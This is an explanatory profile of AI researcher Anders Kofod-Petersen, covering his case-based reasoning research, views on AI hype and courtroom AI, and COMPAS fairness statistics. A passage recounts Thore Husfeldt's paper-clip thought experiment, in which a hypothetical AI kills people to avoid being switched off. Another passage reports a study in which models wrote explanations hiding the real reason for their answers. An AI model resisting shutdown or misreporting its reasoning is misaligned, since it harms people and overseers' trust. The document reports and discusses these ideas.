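# Anders Kofod-Petersen on AI hype, ethics and risk

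## Who is Anders Kofod-Petersen, and what has he worked on?

Anders Kofod-Petersen is a computer scientist who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). He is a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and a former deputy director of the Alexandra Institute, a Danish company that brings university computing research into business. He now runs a Copenhagen start-up that tests eyesight with a phone camera. Since at least 2015 he has also talked and written about AI for a general audience, mostly about what it can really do, whether it makes sense to call a program ethical, and who should make sure people use AI properly.

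For most of his research career, he built AI programs that reasoned from a modest store of past examples, and a person could look up which example had produced an answer. These programs work quite differently from the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text.

### Career

Kofod-Petersen first tried to become a chef. He then looked for a way to make science fiction without being a writer and came across AI, as he recalled in a 2020 interview with a conference organiser (Response-ability.tech, *Anders Kofod-Petersen*).

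Both of his theses come from NTNU. His NTNU staff page, *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, lists a 2002 master's thesis titled *Adaptive Behaviour Based Robotics using On-Board Genetic Programming*. A behaviour-based robot works from simple reactions to what its sensors detect, without a central plan. Genetic programming produces the code for these reactions by generating many small programs, testing them, keeping the best, and recombining and altering those to make the next generation. "On-board" means that this happens on the robot itself. For his doctorate, completed in 2007, he moved to case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar past case and adapting its solution.

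He also did research at SINTEF, a large independent research organisation in Trondheim, which published reports with his name on them between 2002 and 2013. Several are about technology for old or ill people who live at home, including one from 2012 on a first trial with three users in Trondheim. His academic papers cover more varied subjects, including traffic lights, fashion recommendations, digital body maps on which cancer patients draw their pain, and a program that assembles armies for the tabletop game Warhammer.

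By 2017 he was deputy director of the Alexandra Institute and an adjunct (part-time) professor of applied AI at NTNU, according to a conference biography from that year by the Nordic research organisation NordForsk.

The date he left the institute is less certain. He still held the post in 2020. According to Danish company-register data in companydata.dk's *Anders Kofod-Petersen*, he became chair of the eyesight company OptikosPrime in February 2021 and took up four directorships between July and December that year, including PiedBoeuf on 20 August and OptikosPrime on 10 December. Four directorships are harder to combine with a full-time job than chairing one small start-up, so he most likely left in the middle of 2021. By January 2026, the Alexandra Institute's *Kunstig intelligens* ("Artificial intelligence") page named Mie Hvas as head of its AI lab and did not mention him.

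Kofod-Petersen's primary occupation, according to his NTNU page, is PiedBoeuf, which helps industrial firms use AI. That may be out of date, since the newest publication on the page is from 2019 and he now appears in public mainly for OptikosPrime. That firm was founded in 2020 and has between 11 and 50 staff, according to The Hub's company profile, *OptikosPrime*. The charity Sightsavers (2025) has connected it with eye-care partners in Africa and Asia. Kofod-Petersen wanted local data from there because, he said, such tools are only as effective as the data behind them. In January 2026 the company announced that its software had derived a complete glasses prescription from a single phone photo, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Smartphone app claims to deliver full eye prescriptions* (2026). Clinical validation and regulatory work were still to be done.

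He therefore has a commercial interest in AI, as he did at the Alexandra Institute, where firms paid for his staff's help with AI.

### Case-based reasoning

Researchers usually describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The program first *retrieves* the stored case most like the new problem. It *reuses* that case's solution, with changes where the two problems differ. Someone then checks the result, or tries it out, and *revises* it if it is wrong. Finally, the program learns by *retaining* the new problem and its corrected solution as another case.

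Kofod-Petersen applied the method to context-aware systems, which adjust their behavior to the user's situation, such as place, time and the people present. In an invented example of how the first step might work, a hospital program has to identify what kind of meeting is going on so that it can fetch the right documents. One stored case is a pre-ward round, the morning meeting where a physician and a nurse go through the patients, and the other is the ward round itself. To compare the current meeting with each case, the program gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results.

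| Feature | Weight | Present situation | Stored case A: pre-ward round | Stored case B: ward round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 0.5 | Doctor's office | Doctor's office (1) | Patient's room (0) |
| People present | 0.3 | Physician, nurse | Physician, nurse (1) | Physician, nurse, patient (0.67) |
| Time | 0.2 | 09:15 | 08:45 (0.5) | 09:15 (1) |
| Total score | | | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In this example, place scores 1 if it is the same and 0 if not. For people, the program divides the number present in both situations by the number present in either. For time, it subtracts one point for each hour of difference. Case A is clearly the better match, so the program treats the meeting as a pre-ward round and fetches the patient charts. If the nurse tells it this is wrong, it stores the correction.

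The answer depends heavily on the choice of weights. If time had a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, case A would score 0.60 and case B about 0.87, and the same program with the same memory would give the opposite answer.

### The hospital study

Kofod-Petersen built a more elaborate system with Agnar Aamodt, an NTNU colleague, on top of CREEK, a program that came out of Aamodt's doctoral work. Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt (2006) complained in *Contextualised Ambient Intelligence through Case-Based Reasoning* that many existing systems treated context as little more than location. They also thought that earlier case-based systems compared situations with too little knowledge of what the features meant, a criticism that applies to the invented example above. CREEK keeps its cases inside a network of general knowledge about the hospital. From that network it can infer that room LK4 is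 a doctor's office, and that a doctor's office is a kind of location.

The data came from St. Olav Hospital in Trondheim. For a month, a medical student followed staff on two wards and recorded the room, the time, who was there and in what role, and which patient was concerned in each situation. This produced 197 situations in cardiology and 163 in gastroenterology. The cardiology situations fell into eight types, such as ward rounds, examinations and discharge meetings. The plan was to give the program about two-thirds of one consultant's situations with the right answers attached, and test whether it could classify the rest.

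In a worked example, the program matched an unknown meeting at 09:15 to a stored pre-ward round at 09:10 with a strength of 88%. It adopted that case's goal of evaluating the patient's treatment and drew up five steps, listing the people or documents that could supply the information for each. Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt compared this plan with what the student had seen and concluded that it "easily encompasses" the real sequence. That is true of four of the five steps. In the other, the nurse reported a blood test result, but the program had listed only the patient chart and the hospital's administration system as sources.

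Three years later, Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt (2009) reported in *Case-Based Reasoning for Situation-Aware Ambient Intelligence* that the program had performed "at an acceptable level" when tested on the hospital-ward task, despite some problems with the implementation. The abstract gives no figure for "acceptable". For comparison, pre-ward rounds made up 66 of the 197 cardiology situations, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right about a third of the time on that ward.

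The hospital data also left out part of the problem. A person had recorded who was in the room and in what role, but a working system would have to detect this through sensors. In 2006 Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt regarded that as an engineering problem that did not affect their method. They also left open how the program should keep learning once in use. It could ask the staff whether it had guessed right, which they expected to be intrusive, or try to infer the answer from what people did next, which they expected to be harder. Kofod-Petersen's *Challenges in Case-Based Reasoning for Context Awareness in Ambient Intelligent Systems* discusses several well-known problems of the method that recur in this setting.

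### Systems that explain themselves

In a second line of research, mostly with his NTNU colleague Jörg Cassens, Kofod-Petersen studied what users should be able to expect from such a program. The two began with how people work, drawing on activity theory, a school of psychology that studies what people do by looking at their goals, tools and community. In *Using Activity Theory to Model Context Awareness*, Cassens and Kofod-Petersen (2006) used the theory to structure the program's model of a workplace and to decide what an observer there should record.

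They then turned to explanation. Hospital staff have to be able to trust software in the walls and in their pockets if it is going to act without anyone pressing a button. In their 2007 paper *Explanations and Case-Based Reasoning in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, Cassens and Kofod-Petersen argued that one of the most important ways a system can gain that trust is by explaining its own behaviour. They wanted designers to start from the explanations users would need and build the system around them, rather than add an explanation feature at the end.

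Case-based reasoning is well suited to explaining answers because the program can point to the past case it used and show which features matched. CREEK displayed a structure of this kind next to its 88% match. People want different things from an explanation. A nurse may want to know how the program reached its answer, or may only want a reason to believe it is right. In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (2008), Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt described how CREEK could serve some of these purposes and called explanation a core capability of an intelligent system.

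His argument linking explanation and trust was about design. Its weakness is that a clear explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. He held this view years before he began telling general audiences what to demand of AI.

### The Alexandra Institute

The Alexandra Institute is a non-profit company that specialises in computing. Denmark's research ministry has approved it to bring university research into companies. Kofod-Petersen described that task to Response-ability.tech with some irony, saying that Danish companies should earn more so that they hire more people, who pay more tax, which keeps his children's school free. The institute doesn't specialise in one industry. Its projects included drones, art installations that visitors could chat with, and programs that predict which customers are about to leave a bank. He estimated that about 80% of the staff came from the natural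 sciences, and the rest included anthropologists and people with a background in economics.

He had once run a consultancy. Consultancies do well when clients have to call again, he said, but the institute had succeeded when a client's own people could carry on the work without it.

He was deputy director and also managed the institute's Data Science and Engineering Lab, which combined machine learning (fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand) with ordinary software engineering. He also led DABAI, the Danish Center for Big Data Analytics Innovation, a public-private partnership. Its budget was DKK 117 million, including 45 million from the state's Innovation Fund Denmark, according to his 2020 speaker biography, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Anders Kofod-Petersen*.

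In 2020, he was proudest of a smaller project on software for processing Danish. Most research on language software deals with English, and a few years earlier Danish companies had almost nothing to work with. Those that wanted to process Danish text were each building the same basic tools, which he found "completely idiotic". The institute adapted the best available methods to Danish and put the results in an open-source repository that any company could use. The institute has continued this kind of work since he left, and in early 2026 it was advertising a conference on a new open dataset of spoken Danish.

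### Where his views survive

His opinions on AI appear in a small number of sources. The earliest is a 2015 opinion piece for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, *Roboter kan ikke alt* ("Robots can't do everything"). The others include interviews, of which the 2020 one is the most useful on ethics, and a report that Microsoft Denmark commissioned. His talks are less well documented. NTNU lists only the titles of his 2016 lectures on machine learning and on the past, present and future of AI, but there is a short summary of his 2020 conference talk on ethics, bias and fairness. His statements from 2025 and 2026 for OptikosPrime are about eye tests and the data they need.

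NTNU's list contains nothing from Danish newspapers or broadcasters. Its entries for public outreach stop in 2016, so they miss the period from 2017 on, when he was speaking as deputy director of a Danish institute. The evidence of his views comes mainly from what he wrote for Norwegian readers and told English-speaking audiences, nearly all of it before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

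## What does he think AI can do, and what does he call hype?

In 2020, Kofod-Petersen thought AI could already do a fair amount of work that firms had recently paid people to do, and that many of the firms buying it did not know what they were getting. He told Response-ability.tech, "It's smoke and mirrors you're buying", the closest he has come on record to calling AI hype. He was complaining about the market and was fairly positive about the technology itself, though he had a reservation about understanding that has not held up well.

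The record starts with *Roboter kan ikke alt*, the NRK opinion piece that NTNU dates to 2015.

### Schools, 2018

His next dated views are about education. Microsoft and a communications agency interviewed him and 22 other politicians, researchers and business people for *Kunstig intelligens i Danmark* ("Artificial intelligence in Denmark"), a Microsoft report published in April 2018. The report cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that automation would replace 470,000 Danish jobs by 2030 and create 495,000 others, for which people would need the right skills.

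Kofod-Petersen said the most important thing was to have capable people, and not only in technical subjects, and that this would take a long time. He asked what Danish children learn when they start first grade, and whether the country had adapted the whole course of education to a new kind of learning. He said that, of course, it had not done so yet.

He did not describe the new kind of learning, so it is hard to check whether Danish schools have since caught up. Of the people Microsoft interviewed, 57% shared his worry that Denmark would not educate and retrain people in time, making it the most common concern on the list. Only 9% were concerned that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Microsoft did not publish individual answers, so we can't tell from these figures what he thought about jobs.

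He also said in the report that a system must be able to account for its own behaviour, as he and Cassens had argued in 2007.

By 2020, Kofod-Petersen was saying of universities that anthropologists knew too little about technology and that technical people needed more anthropology. His NTNU page lists only one course, a teamwork course called "Saving the planet whilst making money with Artificial Intelligence".

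### Language and understanding, 2020

In the 2020 interview he said that modern methods generally beat people on most standard language tests, such as transcribing speech, "as long as it does not involve too much proper understanding".

A standard test gives people and programs the same material and scores both against known answers. For transcription, the usual score is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a program makes 50 such errors in a 1,000-word recording and a typist makes 60, the program has the lower error rate, 5% against 6%, but the score doesn't measure whether either understood the conversation.

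He didn't say what he meant by "proper understanding". The practical reading is that some tasks can't be done well without grasping what the material means, and that programs would do worse than people on those tasks. Two results from November 2026 are strong evidence against this being true of AI today.

The first is in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the systems could not have copied an existing answer. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their definitions look almost the same, and there are fast ways to calculate the determinant. But the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications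 needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

The other result comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best system managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). More than half of the projects still fell below professional standard, so a client could not hand over everything. But a freelancer has to work out what the client wants, and programs that could not handle meaning would not score this high.

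He may instead have meant an inner grasp that a program could lack however well it performed. Elsewhere in the interview he said of AI that "it doesn't know anything", which suggests this reading. If so, neither result would refute him, and it is hard to see what test score could. But that claim is of little use to a buyer, who needs to know what the system will get right.

Others didn't expect this either. Morten Axel Pedersen, an anthropologist who now leads the University of Copenhagen's work on AI, said in Uniavisen's *Here is UCPH's new deputy prorector for AI* (2026) that nobody had seen the development coming. He said that even the most committed machine-learning people were surprised at how well generative AI works, and that it is still something of a mystery why it works.

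### Work that firms used to hire people for

Kofod-Petersen's second claim in 2020 was that software could do many things that firms had hired people to do only a few years earlier. His examples were churn prediction, which the Alexandra Institute did for banks, and partly automated customer service. A churn program learns from records of past customers, some of whom left, and then estimates how likely each current customer is to leave.

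He also saw a change in how people and computers work together. He said computers had been "basically just hammers", which lie on the desk until someone picks them up. He expected more mixed-initiative systems, where either the person or the program can take the next step, so his computer might prompt him to do something. His hospital program had been an early attempt at this.

This was a claim about tasks, and he made no forecast about employment. A bank can use a program to predict churn and keep the analyst for other work. The claim has held up well. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are whole assignments, much larger than the tasks he described.

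He was less confident that firms could keep such systems working. He said companies were not yet good enough at noticing when a model drifts or the world changes. For example, a bank's program might learn that customers who stop visiting their branch tend to leave the bank. If the bank then closes half its branches, thousands of content customers will stop visiting and the program will flag them all, even though its code hasn't changed and it may have passed every test on the old data.

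### AI projects as organisational projects

His third claim was that a firm that thinks of its planned AI project as an IT project would do better to give him half the money, keep the other half and do nothing. That way, he said, he and the firm would both make money and there would be no disaster.

AI changes who does what. A churn score is useless until the bank decides who will call the customers at risk of leaving and what the caller may offer. The bank also has to decide whether an adviser who knows a customer can overrule the program. He compared the system to a new colleague who "just happens to be made out of silicon". A project therefore needs people who understand how the staff work, such as anthropologists, or it will produce "another black box in the corner going bing". He also thought that firms using agile methods, where a team builds software in short rounds, risked cutting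 hard problems into pieces that were too small and doing the thinking afterwards.

Others in Denmark had noticed the same problem, though people who sold advice also stood to gain from pointing it out. The passage on hype in the 2018 Microsoft report quotes the consultant Hanne Shapiro, not Kofod-Petersen. Almost every week, she met people at seminars who thought AI was something you could just plug in and did not realise how much training it took or how good the data had to be.

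Research on programmers gives his claim some support. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers would be doing more than twice as much coding per release. One would expect roughly this if AI speeds up coding but the rest of the organisation works as before, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it.

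*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers at a single firm, which had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per person did double, and the share later reversed did not rise, so there was no obvious drop in quality. But developers can easily propose more changes when management has set a target, and the count is weak evidence of whether customers got better software.

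Neither study compares firms that reorganised around AI with firms that simply installed it, so neither can test his claim. My guess is that the moderate version is right and firms get much less out of AI if they change nothing else. The version in his joke, where doing nothing is better, looks too strong. A 30% rise in releases is a useful gain, and the teams behind it probably had not all redesigned their organisations first.

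The University of Copenhagen is running its AI programme much as Kofod-Petersen recommended. It has set aside DKK 110 million over three years to change how it works, researches and teaches, beyond providing new tools, according to Computerworld's *I en kælder lægger KU's nye AI-chef Morten Axel Pedersen sin plan* (2026). Pedersen, the university's new head of AI, leaves each discipline to work out where AI belongs and hopes to make his job unnecessary by the end of the programme. He only started on 1 September 2026, so there are no results yet.

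### Catastrophe: Husfeldt and Pedersen

Kofod-Petersen does not discuss ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities) or existential risk from AI (the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) in any of his known public statements. Two other Danish academics have directly addressed AI catastrophe.

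Arildsen (2019), in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), interviewed Thore Husfeldt, who studies algorithms at the IT University of Copenhagen. Husfeldt described the AI of the time as narrow. A chess program solves one well-defined problem very well, but it has no will of its own and cannot set itself a new task. He pointed out that researchers in 1950 took chess as a good measure of intelligence and thought telling faces apart was trivial, because one-year-olds can do it, but telling faces apart turned out to be harder for computers than chess.

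This is similar to Kofod-Petersen's reservation about standard tests, since both men warned against reading too much into a machine's success at one task. Their descriptions are now out of date in the same way, because one general-purpose model can now complete a large share of varied freelance projects.

Husfeldt made a claim about AGI that Kofod-Petersen has not. He thought that even a general AI with a harmless task could, in the extreme case, wipe out humanity, and he used a well-known thought experiment to explain why. Someone asks a computer to make a million paper clips as cheaply as possible. It cannot finish the job if it no longer exists, and the greatest threat to its existence is people, who might switch it off, so unless someone has told it not to, it starts by killing them. It can do this without malice if it has a goal and understands well enough what could stop it. Husfeldt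 suggested that AI researchers might one day have to include safety considerations in their project descriptions, as researchers on infectious diseases do.

He mainly feared a more immediate danger, that people whose values he did not share would use AI and other digital technologies as a weapon. He thought these technologies already made total surveillance possible. Such surveillance would be hard to argue against because some of it would do good. For example, if a man drinks three large beers in an hour and gets into his car, his card payments, phone and car lock could in principle reveal this in time to stop him, and few people would put his privacy above the lives of schoolchildren on the road.

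Kofod-Petersen agrees with Husfeldt that AI should be judged by how people use it, but they differ on what belongs in the discussion. In 2020 Kofod-Petersen complained that people mix up AI with the power of what he called "monster companies", which he blamed on bad policy, and he wanted to keep the two debates apart. Husfeldt treated AI and other digital technology as one problem. Kofod-Petersen had corporate monopolies in mind and Husfeldt mostly state control, so they don't contradict each other outright. But Husfeldt's approach seems better suited to surveillance, because a camera network and a program that recognises faces are far more dangerous together than apart.

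Pedersen spoke during a much more heated debate. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the race towards more advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the industry to slow down, with some support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk, according to Computerworld's *Mens it-giganterne selv begynder at slå bremserne i* (2026). Pedersen also saw enormous risks, but he did not accept the best-known scenarios and thought a more realistic catastrophe would not begin with the machines.

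That puts Pedersen at odds with Husfeldt, at least over how much priority to give the paper-clip machine. Kofod-Petersen has no recorded position on it. He and Pedersen agree that bringing in AI means changing an organisation, and that education has to change. Pedersen is more specific about education. He told Uniavisen that some courses should allow AI and examine students on how they used it, while other exams should still require pen and paper.

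Kofod-Petersen and Pedersen differ over who is in charge at work. Kofod-Petersen's silicon colleague might ask him to do something. Pedersen expects most people with a master's degree to become a kind of manager of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A human would be present before and during the work and would check it at the end. He also expects generative AI to change society about as deeply as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, and says colleagues feel as if their teams had grown tenfold. Kofod-Petersen made no claim on that scale in 2020. The programmers' figures are a reason to be cautious about the tenfold feeling, since people can do far more work without the amount they finish growing nearly as much.

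## Can an AI system be unethical, and does it belong in court?

In 2020 Kofod-Petersen argued that an AI system cannot be unethical, because only the people who build and use it can be. He also argued that courts should use AI, because software is easier to correct than judges. He was mostly right about who is to blame. His case for AI in court is incomplete, because people can only correct a program once they have decided what a correct sentence would be.

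### The argument

When Response-ability.tech asked Kofod-Petersen to define responsible AI, he replied, "So, to be annoying, it doesn't exist!" He said AI is amoral, so only the way people use it can be called responsible or irresponsible. He doubted that even "responsible usage of AI" needed a name, since it comes down to being responsible in general.

His reason was that AI doesn't know anything, which is much harder to defend now than it was then. A better reason is that nobody can fine a program or send it to prison, so when it harms someone, a person or a company has to answer for it. Microsoft had included the same idea in its six principles for AI in 2018, writing that the people who design and introduce a system are responsible for how it works. Kofod-Petersen insisted that his objection to the phrase "responsible AI" was more than semantics, because people go on to demand that the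 AI itself be responsible.

He then argued that a biased system repeats what people have taught it. Bias here means that a decision procedure, human or machine, systematically treats groups of people differently. He said he could not think of an unethical AI that did anything except automate what people were already doing. He compared such a system to a mirror and said that people who disliked what they saw should look at themselves.

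Blaming the system could therefore do harm, because people can say that the program is misbehaving and leave it at that, which "kind of closes up the debate". Suppose a bank's lending program turns down too many applicants from one district because the bank's loan officers always did. If the bank scraps the program and goes back to the loan officers, the applicants are no better off.

He concluded that the same requirements should apply whoever makes the decision. People are better at some decisions and machines at others, and he objected to the unspoken assumption that humans are the gold standard. If we don't like how courts sentence people, he said, we can open up the software and "fiddle around in the engine room" until we are "happy with the result", which nobody can do with a judge. He thought that in many cases bringing in software was the only responsible thing to do, even if the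 software was just statistics.

The summary of his conference talk that year, also published by Response-ability.tech, went further and called certain properties of AI methods the best thing that had ever happened to ethics and fairness. It did not name the properties, but judging by the interview, he probably meant that people can open and adjust the software.

### His American example

His main example was an American system that predicts how many years a person should spend in prison. He said it had learned this from thousands of court verdicts, so if its answers were unethical, they reflected how courts had been treating people. He did not name the system, but he most likely meant COMPAS, the best-known tool of this kind, which had set off a large public argument in 2016 about biased software in US courts. If he did mean COMPAS, his description of it was wrong.

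COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, which estimates how likely they are to reoffend. The score is based on up to 137 pieces of information from the defendant's answers and criminal record, not including race. A judge may consider a high score when deciding on bail or a sentence, but COMPAS does not calculate prison terms or predict what a judge would decide.

Programs closer to his description do exist. Courts in Malaysia, for example, have tried one that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape.

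The mistake matters because a program trained on verdicts would copy judges' decisions, while a risk score depends on records of arrests and charges. Those records reflect both what people did and where the police looked. If two groups use drugs equally often and the police search one twice as much, that group will look more likely to reoffend. COMPAS may still be a mirror, but it would partly reflect how the police work, and better judges would not correct that part.

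The argument over COMPAS began when Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They found that both kinds of error favoured white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

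Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The rating therefore indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race.

### Why the company could not satisfy everyone

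Both sides had their numbers right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this was possible with a formula that links the two kinds of fairness:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend. Northpointe relied on this measure.
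- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. This was ProPublica's main complaint.

Suppose a program works equally well for two groups in Northpointe's sense, with a PPV of 0.6 for both, and misses 40% of the reoffenders in each (an FNR of 0.4). Half of one group reoffends and 30% of the other does. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

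| | Group where 50% reoffend | Group where 30% reoffend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group on the left as in the other group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both. No programmer can remove this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never flags the wrong person. In ProPublica's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so Northpointe faced the same problem.

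Kofod-Petersen's engineer can still change the program. But to lower the false positive rate to 17% in both groups while keeping its flags 60% reliable, the program would have to miss about 74% of reoffenders in the group on the left, compared with 40% in the other. More people would become victims of crimes that a stricter setting might have prevented. Someone has to decide how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and whether the groups should share that burden equally. This is a moral choice, and because people disagree about it, not everyone will be "happy with the result".

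He could fairly reply that the formula applies equally to judges. A judge who keeps some defendants in jail because they seem dangerous also has a false positive rate, but never has to state it. That rate also differs between groups if their reoffending rates differ. A court can run a program on 10,000 old cases before using it on anyone, publish the error rates and let politicians argue about them. ProPublica could make its case partly because it had thousands of COMPAS scores to check. This is a strong argument for measuring decisions, which software makes far easier, but it doesn't support the claim that we can keep adjusting until the problem goes away.

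He also made judges sound harder to correct than they are. Higher courts can overturn their sentences, and lawmakers set minimums, maximums and guidelines. These methods are slower and cruder than editing a program, but a bad edit can affect every court that uses the program at once.

### Bias that people add by design

The people who build an AI system sometimes introduce a bias that was not in the decisions it replaces, so the claim that unethical AI only automates what people already do is too strong.

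In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a clear case from American health care, a program that picked patients for extra help. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but had the program predict future health costs instead. Because the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated the Black patients as needing less help. This would happen even with perfectly accurate cost records, because the mistake was to treat cost as a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this mistake would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

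This counts against the mirror metaphor but supports the engine room one. The designers' choice turned unequal spending into a judgement about who was ill, even if no doctor had made that judgement. After finding the problem, the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Correcting thousands of doctors that quickly would be very hard.

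Kofod-Petersen's own firm, PiedBoeuf, later helped Danish Standards, the national standards body, develop *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a guide that covers this kind of bias. The University of Copenhagen's computer science department and the consultancy Bureau M also worked on it. The guide covers both bias in data and bias that developers introduce when they choose a method or decide which factors to include. One example is a face-recognition system trained only on white faces, which can fail when used on dark-skinned people even if no human ever had that difficulty.

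The slides for the webinar launching Dansk Standard's guide *Håndtering af bias i kunstig intelligens* ("Managing bias in AI") list Kofod-Petersen on the expert panel but do not record what he said. The guide's foreword credits organisations rather than individuals, so the guide's position is not necessarily his. The guide does suggest a better version of his argument, in which people are still responsible for the bias, but those people include the developers.

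### Can anyone take the software apart?

In the 2018 Microsoft report, two years before the interview, he had set a condition that courtroom software would have to meet: "A system must be able to rationalise its own behaviour." He called transparency and information the key. The Danish word he used, *rationalisere*, leaves some doubt about what he meant, since rationalising a decision can mean giving the real reason for it or finding a respectable one afterwards.

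Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a guide to transparency developed with the Alexandra Institute while Kofod-Petersen was the institute's deputy director, distinguishes "transparency", an explanation of how a system reached its conclusion, from "justification", an explanation of why the answer should satisfy the person receiving it. A defendant needs transparency. If a program adds a year to a sentence because of the defendant's postcode, a persuasive paragraph about the seriousness of the crime is worse than no explanation, because it hides the grounds for an appeal.

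Some programs can't easily give a real explanation. The Danish guide warns that the choice of method determines how transparent a program can be. In the case-based programs Kofod-Petersen built in the 2000s, a person could find the old case that produced an answer and remove it. An engineer cannot simply pick out the numbers that made a large language model's sentence too long, because billions of them contribute to each answer.

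Such a model can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may be false. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern.

A company can also keep a simple program secret. Northpointe treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it. The court required a written warning about the tool's limits and ruled that the score must not decide a sentence by itself. Neither the defendant nor the judge could look inside the program the way Kofod-Petersen had in mind.

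Courts can avoid that problem by refusing to buy secret software, and they might lose very little accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Anyone could check that formula with a pocket calculator. Kofod-Petersen's remark that the software "could be just statistics" looks wise, and so does his demand from 2018. Unless that demand is met, the claim that software is easier to correct than a judge holds only for the software's owner.

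Complex models are harder to understand, but a court can still test them. It can run the same case through a program twice, changing only the defendant's name or ethnicity, and compare the two sentences. That is very hard to do with a judge, who would remember the case. The test can reveal a bias without explaining it, which may be enough to reject a program but doesn't much help a defendant who wants to know why she got four years.

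### What would a good sentence be?

Jesper Ryberg, a philosopher at Roskilde University (RUC), raises a more basic problem. In a 2025 article, he argued that we don't yet have the ethical criteria to say what it means for one sentencing algorithm to perform better than another. Ryberg co-leads a research centre with a DKK 21 million grant from the Carlsberg Foundation. According to RUC's *Center for Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence (CenCAI)* page, the centre's researchers study this question and whether replacing judges with machines could ever be justified.

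He began with risk scores, for which accuracy is the obvious measure, and compared them to Covid tests. A false positive keeps a healthy person at home for a few days, while a false negative lets an infected person go out and meet others, so a less accurate test can be better if it gives fewer false negatives. With risk scores, a false positive may mean extra time in prison. How bad that is depends partly on whether the longer sentence is more than the crime deserves, and theories of punishment give no precise answer.

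Ryberg rejected testing programs that propose criminal sentences by whether they match human judges, because judges have biases too. If a biased judge gives eight months where an unbiased one would have given six, a program that proposes six has improved on the judge. He and Kofod-Petersen agree that humans are not the gold standard.

Ryberg's alternative is to judge sentences by our best theory of punishment. But philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most of the candidates give little guidance on how severe a sentence should be. Under many of them, worse crimes should bring harsher sentences. A burglar should then get less than a murderer, but a court still can't tell whether that means six months or two years. Ryberg thinks we can rule out absurd programs, such as one that gives every offender a life sentence, but that we currently have no proper way to choose between two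 reasonable programs, or between a judge working alone and a judge with a program's advice.

The legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposed a way around this, which was to compare AI with the judges we have rather than with an ideal that nobody has reached. Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reject his proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* (2022), arguing that one still has to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement.

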